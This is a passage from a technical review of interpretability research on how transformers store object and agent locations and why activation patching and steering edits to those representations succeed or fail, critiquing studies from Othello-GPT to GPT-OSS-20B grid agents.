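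A patch to a goal's location could fail for the same reason. The new location might reach the part of the network that plans a route, but a later layer could still favour a different move.

### Connections at the semicolons

Maze transformers are closer to the grid-world agent. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, could reconstruct an entire maze from one token with linear probes, but attempts to change the model's route with the probes' directions had little success. A follow-up by some of the same researchers got such edits to work. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained new models on mazes written as lists of connections, where a connection is a pair of neighbouring cells with no wall between them:

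```
(1,2) <--> (1,3) ; (4,4) <--> (4,5) ; (3,0) <--> (2,0) ; ...
```

Each cell has its own token in the vocabulary, so every connection takes four tokens: two cells, an arrow and a semicolon. The connections come in random order, followed by the start, the target and the route, which the model has to complete cell by cell. The training mazes had no loops, so there was only one route.

The researchers studied two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry. In the first layer of both, several attention heads attend from each semicolon to the cells one and three tokens before it, which are the two cells of the connection that just ended. After that layer, the semicolon's activation therefore contains the connection, although a semicolon has no location in the maze.

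To find the directions that encode each connection, Spies and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions. In its usual form it computes

```
features:        f = ReLU(W_enc · activation + b_enc)
reconstruction:  r = W_dec · f + b_dec
training loss:   |activation - r|² + λ × (sum of all features)
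```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary is larger than the activation, here 2,048 features for 512 numbers, and the last term of the loss penalises using many features at once. The training uses no labels, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand how the model divides up the maze, but they have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Spies and colleagues did this by training decision trees to predict from the features whether the maze contained a given connection, then checking which features the trees used.

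Editing a feature means changing one number in f and putting the new reconstruction back into the model. If d_k is feature k's direction, the effect is

```
edited activation = r + (new value - old value) × d_k
```

Putting back the unedited reconstruction didn't change the models' behaviour, so the autoencoder had kept the information that behaviour required. Researchers have used similar tools on chess transformers. *Chessformer* (2026) links features for tactics such as forks and pins to individual squares, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) identifies features by the squares where they are most active. However, knowing what activates a feature doesn't establish what editing it would do.

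In Terry, a single feature encoded each connection almost perfectly. Stan had two, one for the particular connection and one that was active for connections in general. This difference may come from how the models encode token positions. Stan adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. Spies and colleagues suggest that Stan does not fully separate positions from connections. A linear probe trained to detect one connection in such a model could pick up both features, and changing activations along the probe's direction would then alter the general feature too. They think this is why the earlier edits failed, since those models also used learned position vectors. But Stan and Terry also have different numbers of attention heads, and comparing one model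 of each kind can't show that the position encoding causes the difference.

### Adding and removing a connection

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They made each edit after the first layer, at every semicolon, and tested each feature on 200 mazes. They counted an edit as successful if the model then wrote the correct route for the edited maze, and included only cases where its original route had been correct.

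Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. A simpler explanation is that the prompt lists only the connections that exist, so no token contradicts an added one. But when the researchers remove a connection, its two cells are still in the prompt, at most three tokens from the semicolon, and later layers may be able to recover the connection from them.

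The two edits also change different numbers of tokens. An added connection has no semicolon of its own, so the researchers switch its feature on at every semicolon. In a 5×5 maze with every cell reachable and no loops, there are 24 connections, so this changes 24 tokens. Removing a connection effectively changes only one token, because its feature is almost always zero at the other semicolons. Adding a connection at a single semicolon would make the comparison fairer, though that semicolon would then represent two connections.

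In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, but removal could not be tested. A removal test starts with a maze that contains an extra connection and checks whether the edited model behaves as if that connection were missing. The extra connection made the prompt longer than those Stan had learned to handle, and learned position vectors generalise poorly to longer inputs. Stan failed on these prompts before any edit, so its failure afterwards can't show whether removal works. Adding a connection through the autoencoder does not lengthen the prompt, so Stan could sometimes handle an extra connection inside the network that it could not handle as text.

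### Moving the agent

None of the Othello, chess or maze edits changed where an agent was. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) did so with a transformer that directs a taxi between street intersections. The prompt gives the origin, the destination and the first move, which takes the taxi to intersection X. The researchers then edited the activation at that move's token, at layer 11 only, as if the taxi were at another intersection, T:

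```
new activation = activation - β × direction for X + α × direction for T
```

The researchers chose X and T so that each was one move from the destination but required a different move to get there. In 200 test scenes, the edited model chose the correct move from T 93.0% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8.0% when the edit used the directions of random intersections. They used the same 200 scenes to compare edit strengths, so 93.0% may be slightly too high. Across the map, they could test 4,202 intersections. For 94.0% of these, adding the intersection's direction produced the right move in more than half of its scenes.

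The result is hard to explain as an edit to the chosen move, because the right move from T depends on the destination, which the direction for T does not specify. To move correctly for different destinations, the model has to combine the new location with the destination, which the researchers left unchanged.

### Why these edits might work

The edits worked at very different kinds of tokens:

| Model | Input tokens | Where the information was | What follows the edit |
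|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT | Moves | Latest move | One move |
| Leela | Squares | The squares involved in future moves | One move |
| Stan and Terry | Cells, arrows, semicolons | Semicolons | A route |
| Taxi model | Origin, destination, moves | Latest move | One move |

Having one token for each place makes these experiments easier to design, but only Leela had the information about a place at that place's own token. Researchers used other clues to work out where to edit the other models. Othello-GPT and the taxi model compute the next move from the latest token, so information about the current state has to reach that token. In the maze models, attention patterns pointed them to the semicolons. Having one token per cell in GPT-OSS-20B's grid prompt is therefore not enough to tell us where to patch.

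Training on a single task may also help the edits work. Othello-GPT has to track the board to predict legal moves, and it has little else to learn. A general language model learns far more and may have several ways to solve a maze. *MetaOthello* shows that the edits still work when a model learns two games, but the games share a board and most of their structure.

These models also write no reasoning text before they answer. Othello-GPT, Leela and the taxi model output a move immediately after the edit. Stan and Terry write several cells, but no earlier text describes the old route, and they can attend to the edited semicolons throughout. GPT-OSS-20B, however, may write reasoning about the original grid that counteracts an edit to its prompt.

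Saturation is also much less of an obstacle in Othello-GPT than in GPT-OSS-20B. Othello-GPT was trained on games whose moves were picked at random from the legal ones, so it learned to give all legal moves similar probabilities. To count as a success, flipping a disc only has to move a few squares into or out of the top N.

The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these properties matters most. One could test the role of reasoning by training an Othello model to write out the board before each move, then flipping a disc in its activations either before or after it writes the board. If the edit worked only before the board was written, the written board would probably be what blocks later edits.

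## Do pretrained models store an object's location at the object's own token?

The Othello, chess and maze transformers each learned a single kind of task. Vision-language models learn from large, general collections of images and text, and can answer a question such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" about a new photo. A vision encoder turns the photo into image tokens, and a language model processes these tokens and then the question. Two kinds of token could count as the dog's own: the image tokens that cover it and the word "dog". Because the question comes after the image, the word's token can attend to the image tokens and get the dog's location from them.

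Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to test this in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. Each counterfactual pair was a photo and its mirror image with the same question, and they patched one layer at a time. Replacing all the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded later, while replacing all the text tokens had more effect in later layers. Replacing only the objects' words changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers, so the words there evidently carry location information that later layers use.

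### Spatial IDs

The activation of "dog" also encodes what a dog is. To separate out the location, Kang and colleagues generated images with an object in each cell of a 4×4 grid, in front of random backgrounds. Let h(o, c) be the activation of the word for object o, at a given layer, when the object is in cell c. Then

```
ID(o, c) = h(o, c) - average of h(o, ·) over all 16 cells
ID(c)    = average of ID(o, c) over all objects
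```

The subtraction removes whatever stays the same as the object moves, and the average removes whatever is specific to one object. The result, ID(c), is the spatial ID of cell c. The 16 IDs from the middle layers form an approximate grid when plotted along their horizontal and vertical directions.

In their explanation, an attention head attends from the word to the image token showing the object and copies a value vector, which includes the vision encoder's code for that token's position in the image. If the head does this the same way for every object, averaging cancels the content and leaves a linear function of the position code. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) proposes a similar chain, from the encoder's position code through the image tokens to the language model's middle layers, but does not test all of it.

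To change where the model takes an object to be, Kang and colleagues added one cell's ID to the object's word and subtracted the ID of the mirrored cell:

```
new activation = activation + ID(new cell) - ID(mirrored cell)
```

They did this in 11 models on a set of photos with labelled spatial relations, choosing the IDs most likely to reverse each answer. The median share of answers that switched was 64.6%, compared with 29.5% for noise vectors of the same length as the IDs.

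Edits that contained no information about location switched nearly half as many answers as edits that did, so a switched answer alone is weak evidence that the model used the new location. The gap of 35 points shows that the direction of the edit matters, but it may overstate how much. The researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation they were editing. They argue that subtracting the mirrored ID compensates for this, but the two IDs point in opposite horizontal directions, so subtracting one from the other makes the change larger. If the IDs formed a perfectly even grid, moving an object from one edge to the other would shift the activation by roughly 7 to 9.5 times its own length, while a single noise vector would shift it by five times its length. The researchers also picked the three layers where the IDs worked best and took the noise results from the same layers.

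In LLaVA, one of the 11 models, horizontal edits changed the preference between "left" and "right" but not between "above" and "below", and vertical edits did the reverse. This more specific control gives better support, because an edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to affect only the matching preference.

Neither control tests whether the object's word is the right site. For that, Kang and colleagues added the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" in the question and compared how often the answer switched:

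| Model | IDs added to objects' words | IDs added to "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 81.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 72.4% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA 7B | 46.3% | 26.2% |
| LLaVA 13B | 48.3% | 15.3% |

Patching the objects' words clearly worked better than patching other words. The researchers suggest that the other words had an effect because attention spreads location information between words, but some of that effect could be disruption, since noise switched many answers in the main experiment.

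The best site to patch also depends on the question. In another test, two pictures had the same objects in the same places but with their colours exchanged, and the question was about colour. In middle layers, patching the colour words changed the answer much more than patching other words did. Kang and colleagues suggest that each colour word held the location of that colour, and that the model compared this with the object's location.

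### When the prompt asks for reasoning

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tried a similar edit in ten vision-language models while varying the instruction at the end of the prompt. The question asked which quadrant of a photo an object was in and gave four lettered options. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the object's word for each quadrant, then added five times the difference between the target quadrant's average and the true quadrant's. Their score is how often the target letter had the highest logit of the four immediately after the prompt, minus how often it did after adding a random vector of the same length.

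| End of the prompt | Gain at each model's best layer |
|---|---|
| Answer with only the letter | 8.1 to 32.5 points in all ten models |
| "Let's think step by step" | At most 0.6 points in eight models, 4.2 and 12.0 in the others |
| Describe where the object is in the image, then answer with only the letter | 2.2 to 40.3 points in all ten models |

They conclude that step-by-step reasoning in text suppresses the direct route from the object's word to the answer, and that directing the reasoning to the image preserves it. With the answer-only prompt, their controls also confirm that the effect depends on both the word and the direction added to it. Adding the same direction to a different word, or a perpendicular direction to the object's word, changed the score by about three points at most.

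The comparison between prompts is harder to interpret because the logits of A, B, C and D were measured right after the prompt. After "Let's think step by step", a model normally begins to reason, so its logits at that point need not reflect the answer it will eventually give. The image prompt asks for a description first, but it ends with almost the same words as the answer-only prompt. That ending alone could explain why the edit worked again. Adding it to the step-by-step prompt would help separate the two explanations.

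Measurements closer to the final answer show that the edit still has an effect when models reason step by step. Wang and Xu gave three models the reasoning each had written without an edit, then made the edit at the object's word and measured the logits just before the answer letter. Editing at layer 16 raised the target letter's logit by 0.31 to 0.54 more than a random edit did. They also tried making the edit before the models wrote any reasoning, then let them write up to 128 tokens. LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3-14B and Gemma-3-12B lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy and gave the target quadrant 6 to 12 points more often than after noise. All three were among the eight models whose choice of letter had hardly changed when they answered immediately.

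Janus-Pro, a model from DeepSeek, had the opposite mismatch. With the image prompt, the edit had its largest effect on the letters, 40.3 points, but the accuracy of the model's written answers did not fall. An edit's effect on the next token can therefore overstate or understate its effect on what the model writes.

The location may also have moved to another token by the time the model uses it. On a second set of images, Wang and Xu added the object word's direction to the last token of the prompt instead of to the object's word. In InternVL3-8B this gained 45.5 points at layer 20, compared with 11.2 points for the object's word at layer 12. The Gemma models and Janus-Pro did not show this clear shift.

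### Objects moved between boxes

In a photo, the objects stay where they are. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied short texts in which objects change places:

```
The key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, the hat is in Box 2.
Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1. Remove the cup from Box 1.
Box 1 contains the
```

A model could update each object's location as it reads, or go back to the relevant sentences once the last line names a box. If it updates locations as it reads, a probe should recover the location of every object from the final "the". Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on this token in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes found the right box less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the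 box named in the last line were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Tang and colleagues could not decode a running record from the sentences describing each change either, and the final token's activations did not step through the earlier states in order across layers. They conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel when the question arrives. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, could often recover a whole grid from the last prompt token, but choosing a route may require any part of the map, and their prompt already listed what the agent had seen. In Tang and colleagues' task, the last line makes a single box relevant, and the model has to work out the changes itself.

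Tang and colleagues then patched the final "the" using a donor text with the same structure but different objects and a different sentence order. When they patched the middle layers, the model named the object in the recipient text that came at the same place in the order as the donor's answer had in the donor text. In those layers, the token apparently held a pointer to where in the text the answer was, and later attention heads used it to retrieve the object.

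To find out where the model stores the changes, they trained probes to classify an object as present in a box, removed from it or never there, then erased the directions those probes used. For sentences that removed an object, erasing these directions at the object's word in early layers made the model list the object again. Erasing them at the box number did not, although the probe was more accurate there. For sentences that put an object into a box, erasing them at the box number had a larger effect, though erasing them at the object's word also had some effect.

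This suggests that the object's word carries a mark meaning "removed" that does not specify a box. If so, an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0 should make the model forget a hat that is actually in Box 3. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B omitted the object from its actual box in 84% of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark at a single layer restored the object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. Correctly predicting an error in ordinary behaviour from the internal finding makes that finding much more convincing than the erasures alone would.

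*Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) studied the reverse question, which box an object is in, using GPT-2 XL and texts with three boxes and two moves. Patching had a notable effect at the last mention of the object or of the box it moved to. The most influential attention heads at the end of the prompt attended to the box's letter in the last sentence that moved the object. So even when asked where an object is, a model may get the answer from the token that names the place.

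### Relations and distances in text

Text-only models can hold locations at an object's word too. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) presented the same arrangements of coloured shapes as images and as written descriptions. They tested three vision-language models and the text-only language models they were built on. When they patched activations between scenes in which two objects had swapped places, the patch had an effect at the scene's tokens in early layers, at the objects' names in the question in later layers, and at the last token in the layers after that.

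Song and colleagues also computed location IDs for the names in the question, much as Kang and colleagues had, and swapped the two objects' IDs. At the best layer, this reversed 46.4% to 65.1% of answers in the text-only models. In the vision-language models, it reversed 53.6% to 87.0% of answers when the models read a description and 75.0% to 93.8% when they received an image. Random directions, shuffled IDs and perpendicular directions had much weaker effects. A model can therefore attach a location to an object's name without an image, although the edits worked better with one.

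*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. When a Llama 3.2 model was given sentences such as "The cup is above the table", the objects' activations clustered by the stated relation. But the researchers made their edits at the last token, just before the model named an object's direction. The model gave the direction they had chosen in 74.3% of 600 cases, from 100% for "above", "below" and "left" to 5% for "behind". An edit at that point might only make the word "left" more likely, so its success does not show that the model reads locations from the objects' own tokens.

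The representation of a stated distance seems to be spread over several tokens. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that described a British town as "near" another city or as a certain number of miles from it. They copied MLP outputs from the "near" prompt into the mileage prompt, five layers at a time, and measured whether the predicted next token became more like that of the "near" prompt. Patching had a strong effect in early layers at the end of the number, such as at "hundred" in "two hundred miles from". The effect was weaker and more diffuse at "miles" and "from".

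De Sabbata and colleagues take the diffuse effect as a sign of a more complex encoding, but call the results preliminary. A strong early effect at the number is expected because the prompts differ there. "Near" is a single token while every stated distance takes at least two, so the patched tokens do not correspond. Some of the diffuse effect could come from this mismatch. Prompts that both state a distance, such as "two hundred miles" and "nine hundred miles", would avoid it.

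### The same object in different tasks

Some robot control models do not store an object's location at the object's word. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Suppose the recipient run has an apple on the left, a banana on the right and the instruction to pick up the apple. In the donor run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the target is on the left in both runs. In this setup, patching the donor's early-layer activations at the noun's token into the recipient run sent the arm to the right, where the banana was in the recipient's scene. The patch transferred which object to pick up, but not its location.

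When the two runs had the same instruction and differed only in where the fruits were, patching the noun had little effect in MolmoAct2. Patching all the text tokens in deeper layers redirected the arm, and at layer 18, patching as few as four of them produced 89% of that effect. Another model, π0.5, also held the target's location at its image tokens, which can attend to the instruction. The experiments covered only 13 pairs of objects and two locations, at the start of each movement.

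Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared tasks within a single model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. At all layers, they patched every text token except the last with activations from a run on a different image, and left the image tokens alone. The model's answer then shows whether it relied on the text tokens or the image tokens. For questions about one object's position relative to another, the answer followed the patched text in 98% of cases with simple shapes and 91.4% with natural photos. For questions about a single object's position in the picture, the answer followed the patched text in 0% of cases with shapes and 89.9% with photos.

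Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a crowded photo the model first has to find the object named in the question, which would bring the location to the question's tokens. Their two sets of images also differ in other ways. For example, the shapes could be in four places, while the photos were only flipped from left to right. When the model had to name an object, listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted some of the information from the direct route to the text. When the researchers blocked the direct route, the model could still answer correctly by using the text instead, so blocking a route may reveal one that the model does not normally use.

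The object's word is a good place to look for its location when the prompt presents a scene and then asks the model to compare two named objects. With one object in a plain picture, the model can read the location from the image tokens. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found the location even in the background tokens. When the objects are in boxes, the model may use the box's name, and a robot's model may use the text after the noun. The object's word must also come after the scene to contain the location. The grid prompts for GPT-OSS-20B give the instructions before the grid, so the word "goal" in the instructions cannot contain the G's location, but the same word in the model's later reasoning can.

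## What happened when the agent and goal were patched in a language model agent?

In two studies, researchers edited activations inside GPT-OSS-20B while it chose moves in a grid. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal and patched the activations at tokens in the prompt and the chat template. Okcu and colleagues changed either the words of the model's reasoning text or the activations at its end. Most of the activation edits failed to redirect the agent, but changing the words usually succeeded.

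### Patches at one layer and at all layers

Arghal and colleagues used pairs of 7×7 grids, selected by the rules described earlier, and patched four sites: the whole grid, only the changed cells, the template tokens before the reasoning, and the template tokens after it. They recorded whether the move changed at all (the any-flip measure).

| Patch | Runs in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| Layer 7, 15 or 23 alone | 0 of 456 |
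| All layers together | All (number of runs not given) |
| Control pairs, where the same move is best in both grids | 0 of 144 |

If the researchers patched every pair at four sites and three layers in both directions, the 456 runs came from 19 pairs, which gives 38 recipient grids with 12 patches each. By the earlier calculation, the upper bound on the true flip rate would then be between 0.7% and 7.6%.

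A third of these runs, those that patched layer 23, probably could not have succeeded. Software usually numbers layers from 0, which would make layer 23 the last of the model's 24 layers. A patched grid token can affect other tokens only through attention in a later layer, and there would be none. Patching the template tokens would not work either, because the last layer's vector at each of them affects only the next token, which is not the move. If the layers are numbered from 1 instead, one layer remains after the patch. The results at layers 7 and 15, about 304 runs, are therefore more informative.

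Arghal and colleagues conclude from the controls that patching does not degrade the model when both grids support the same move. But single-layer patches never changed the move in the main experiment either, so an unchanged move in the controls is little evidence for this. Patching the changed cells at all layers reproduces the donor run, which in the controls has the same best move by design. A positive control would have been more useful, such as replacing only the initial vectors of the changed cells, which has to reproduce the donor run.

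### Is the information distributed across layers?

Arghal and colleagues infer that no single tested layer holds the information that determines the move. They think information about the grid is distributed across layers, so probes can decode it but narrow edits to it cannot easily steer the agent.

The all-layer successes don't support this inference. In the appendix, the researchers write that patching all layers always changed the move, but in the main text they limit this claim to the grid tokens and the token just before the move. As shown earlier, these are the sites where an all-layer patch is certain to work in any transformer if the patch includes the initial vectors and the rest of the text matches.

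The grid results for GPT-OSS-20B show that replacing the grid's vectors at layer 7 or later was not enough to change the model's move, but they can't distinguish a concentrated mechanism from a distributed one. The results would look the same for a transformer that used the grid through a single head, if that head copied the G's location to the end of the prompt in the first layer and no later layer attended to the grid. Patching the grid at layer 7, 15 or 23 would never change that transformer's move, while patching it at all layers always would.

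Patching every layer from 0 upwards, one at a time, would be more informative. The patch must work at layer 0. If it stops working abruptly between two adjacent layers, most of the information probably leaves the grid there. If the logit difference shrinks a little at each of many layers, that would support a distributed process. Arghal and colleagues call for further work to find the smallest effective intervention.

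The success at the token just before the move is puzzling. If the single-layer patches included that token and layer 23 is the last layer, patching the token at layer 23 should also have forced the donor's move, yet the researchers report no changes at any site or layer. They may mean the template tokens after the reasoning, which come a few tokens before the move. In that case success was not guaranteed, and this would be their most informative result, because it would mean that a few tokens after the reasoning can carry enough information to change the move.

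### What happened to the reasoning text?

The paper does not specify whether the patched model kept its old reasoning or wrote new text. The March 2026 README for Arghal and colleagues' code has commands for collecting activations and for training and applying probes, but none for patching.

If the grid patches always changed the move, the model probably wrote new reasoning or answered without any. Had the recipient's old reasoning stayed in place, a donor grid patched in at all layers would have conflicted with it, and the next experiments show that GPT-OSS-20B tends to follow the reasoning in such conflicts.

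But new reasoning should occasionally change the move by chance. In their behavioural tests, the researchers sampled text at a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, and the model made non-optimal moves 2.7% of the time on 7×7 grids. At that rate, about 12 of 456 runs would have produced a non-optimal move even without a patch. Selecting grids that the model had already solved would lower this number, though probably not to zero. The two results are easiest to reconcile if the model wrote new reasoning and always chose the most likely token.

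### Borrowed reasoning

Okcu and colleagues directly tested how much the reasoning text influenced the model's move in the 9×9 maze with a key and a door. They combined the prompt from one decision, A, with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision, B, that had ended in a different move, and then forced the model to answer. Across 396 such combinations, B's move had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, and A's move had 0.13 to 0.17. The prompt still showed A's grid, so the text influenced the answer more than the grid did.

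The figure for the shortest texts is surprisingly high. In ordinary runs, the model gives its eventual move an average probability of only 0.35 after a tenth of its reasoning, yet a tenth of B's reasoning favours B's move more strongly even when attached to the wrong prompt. The selection of pairs may explain this, for instance if B's move was often RIGHT, which the model tends to favour before it has reasoned. Comparing these probabilities with those for prompt A without borrowed text would show how much of the preference came from the text.

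Telling the model to disregard the borrowed reasoning hardly helped. The answer changed in 5.8% of cases, and changed to the intended move in only 1.0%.

A single sentence could also redirect the model. The remark described earlier, which endorsed the model's second choice, changed the answer to that move in about 89% of the 201 cases analysed. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect came from what the remark said.

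### Edits to the last 12 reasoning tokens

For the activation edits, Okcu and colleagues chose the last 12 reasoning tokens (or fewer in very short texts) before the words that forced an answer. They chose this site because a non-linear probe could predict from it how decided the model was, measured as

```
decisiveness = 1 - H / ln 4
H            = -(sum over the four moves m of p(m) ln p(m))
```

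This measure is 0 when all four moves are equally likely and 1 when one move is certain. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning and 0.37 for one that used position.

| Edit | Answer changed to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
| Add a random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
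| Swap in the donor's values along a few directions | 0% |
| Swap in the donor's activations for the whole window, at the best layer | 20.8% |

They conclude that the information at this site is easy to decode, but that the edits they tried gave limited control over the move. They warn that the model may still use the information, and note that they had no steering direction known to work in this model to compare against.

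However, the probe predicts how decisive the model is, while the edits were meant to change which move it prefers. A model that gives LEFT a 90% probability can be exactly as decisive as one that gives RIGHT a 90% probability, so a site could contain excellent information about decisiveness and none about the preferred move. To find out whether the same information can be decoded but not edited, the researchers would have to probe these 12 tokens for the preferred move.

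The sample may also have been small. The 20.8% in the table, the 25.0% for any change of answer after the same swap, and the 29.2% for skipping part of the network are all multiples of 1/24, so there may have been as few as 24 pairs. Five successes in 24 would give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 40%, which doesn't account for choosing the best layer.

Even so, the contrast with the text edits is large. It doesn't show that the model relies on its words more than on its activations, because the model can use its words only through activations. Changing a word changes its initial vector and therefore its vectors at every later layer. The window swap changed the activations of 12 tokens at one layer and left the rest of the reasoning alone. The median reasoning text had 1,480 tokens, so over a thousand others could often still supply the old decision.

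The two kinds of intervention differ in how many layers and how many tokens they change. Patching the same 12 tokens at every layer would test the effect of adding layers, and patching the whole reasoning text at one layer would test the effect of adding tokens. Either patch could fail, because the words that force the answer come between the patched tokens and the answer.

### Why the patches might have failed

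The failed patches have several possible explanations, and different ones may apply at different sites. Each of them predicts something that researchers could check:

| Possible explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Other tokens had already copied the information | Patching the changed cells works at low layers and stops working by layer 7 |
| Several copies were each sufficient | Patching two sites together shifts the logits by more than the sum of their separate effects |
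| Later layers repaired the change | Some later heads or MLPs favour the old move more strongly after the patch |
| The reasoning had already settled the move | The same patch works before any reasoning but fails when the old reasoning is kept |
| The measure missed smaller effects | The logit difference shifts toward the donor's move although the answer stays the same |
| The model does not read the probed tokens | Blocking attention to those tokens leaves the logits unchanged |

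Early copying most likely explains the result for the grid tokens. The probes could already decode the goal's location from the template tokens at layer 7, so the model had copied some information out of the grid by then. Zhang and McCoy's results from patching a changed word in the same model also suggest early copying.

The old location could also return without being copied elsewhere in the prompt. Each reasoning token the model writes passes through all the layers, and at each layer it can attend to the grid's vectors from that layer. A patch at layer 7 leaves the lower layers unchanged, so new reasoning tokens can still get the old goal from those layers and then the new goal from higher ones. To distinguish this from copying within the prompt, researchers could patch every prompt token at layer 7, which would replace any copies. If the patch still failed with new reasoning, the old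 location would probably be coming from the lower layers.

Redundancy and self-repair are easy to confuse. Redundancy means that another copy of the information, which the patch doesn't change, was already affecting the answer. In self-repair, later parts of the network react to the patch and partly cancel its effect. Suppose a patch makes one head contribute 3 logits more toward LEFT and, in response, a later MLP contributes 2 logits more toward RIGHT, so the net shift toward LEFT is only 1 logit. If researchers held the MLP's output at its unpatched value, they would see the full shift of 3 logits. If there were redundant copies but no self-repair, holding later parts fixed would not reveal a hidden effect.

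In Othello-GPT, the layer after an edit flipped a disc back, so the change didn't last. Nobody has measured self-repair in these grid-world patches. But skipping a single attention or MLP part could change the answer, which suggests that any repair at the end of the reasoning is far from complete.

The reasoning text is a better explanation for the weak effect of the window swap than for the failures at the grid tokens. In Okcu and colleagues' runs, the preferred move usually stabilised well before the text stated it. The median gap was 523 tokens among the 753 decisions where the text identifiably stated the final move. Similarly, in *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS-120B from activations far earlier than a monitor could infer them from the text, especially on easy questions that mainly required recall.

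A decision can therefore be present in the activations of many reasoning tokens before the text reveals it, so the model may already have decided even if the text is cut just before it first states a move. A patching experiment would need to cut the reasoning earlier, where forced answers are still divided between moves. If the patch works there but fails after the preference has stabilised, the accumulated reasoning probably blocks it.

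Because of saturation, counting flips could miss small effects in all of the single-layer patches. This is the easiest explanation to test, since computing the logit difference only requires saving four more numbers from each run. It is also compatible with the other explanations. For example, a patch may have a small effect because there are other copies of the patched information.

The last explanation applies mainly to the template tokens before the reasoning, where the cognitive-map probes worked best. The main text does not list these tokens among those where patching every layer succeeded. If patching them at every layer failed, the map decoded there was not enough to redirect the agent. Later tokens can attend directly to the grid, so the map may be unnecessary. This explanation cannot account for the failures at the grid tokens, because the model has to get the goal's location from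 the grid at some layer.

### When reading succeeds and editing fails

Okcu and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether activation patching shows where to edit a model's weights. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers. Separately, they used ROME to change the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a chosen false answer.

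The patching results barely helped predict how well a fact could be edited at a given layer. At layer 6, the correlation between the patching score and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching results raised this to only 94.8%.

However, the edits' average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the patching results had little variation to explain. The large share of variation explained by the choice of layer may mostly reflect the edits' failure at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks. Patching predicted success best when the edit had to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task similar to their patching experiment, but the choice of layer was still the better predictor.

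Their result is almost the reverse of the grid-world result. They could edit facts at layers where patching showed little sign of them, while the grid-world researchers could decode information at sites where their edits failed. A weight edit can override a fact without altering the site where it was stored. Both results are evidence against choosing where to edit merely because another method finds information there, but they don't imply a common mechanism.

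*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison. It studied what Llama 3.1 models infer about their users by training decoders for them. Each decoder was a copy of the language model, trained to take the activations from the user's message and answer questions such as which country the model infers the user lives in.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared a decoder that used one middle layer with one that used every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading the activations. To steer the model, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, then put the adjusted activations back into the model and observed its behaviour. Steering with the all-layer decoder worked well for most of the changes tested. With the single-layer decoder, the adjustments changed the decoder's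 answer but had much less effect on the model's behaviour.

This shows a danger in editing activations with a probe. The edit only has to change the probe's output, and it may do so along directions that the model hardly uses. In a grid world, researchers could similarly edit an activation until the cognitive map showed the goal in another cell, and the agent might still walk to the old one.

Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder on the keys and values from every layer instead of the residual stream. It read about as well as the others but steered as poorly as the single-layer decoder, so using more layers is not always enough. The all-layer residual stream decoder steered successfully, but this doesn't identify a compact representation of the user, because steering with it changes the whole user message at every layer, which is close to rewriting the message.

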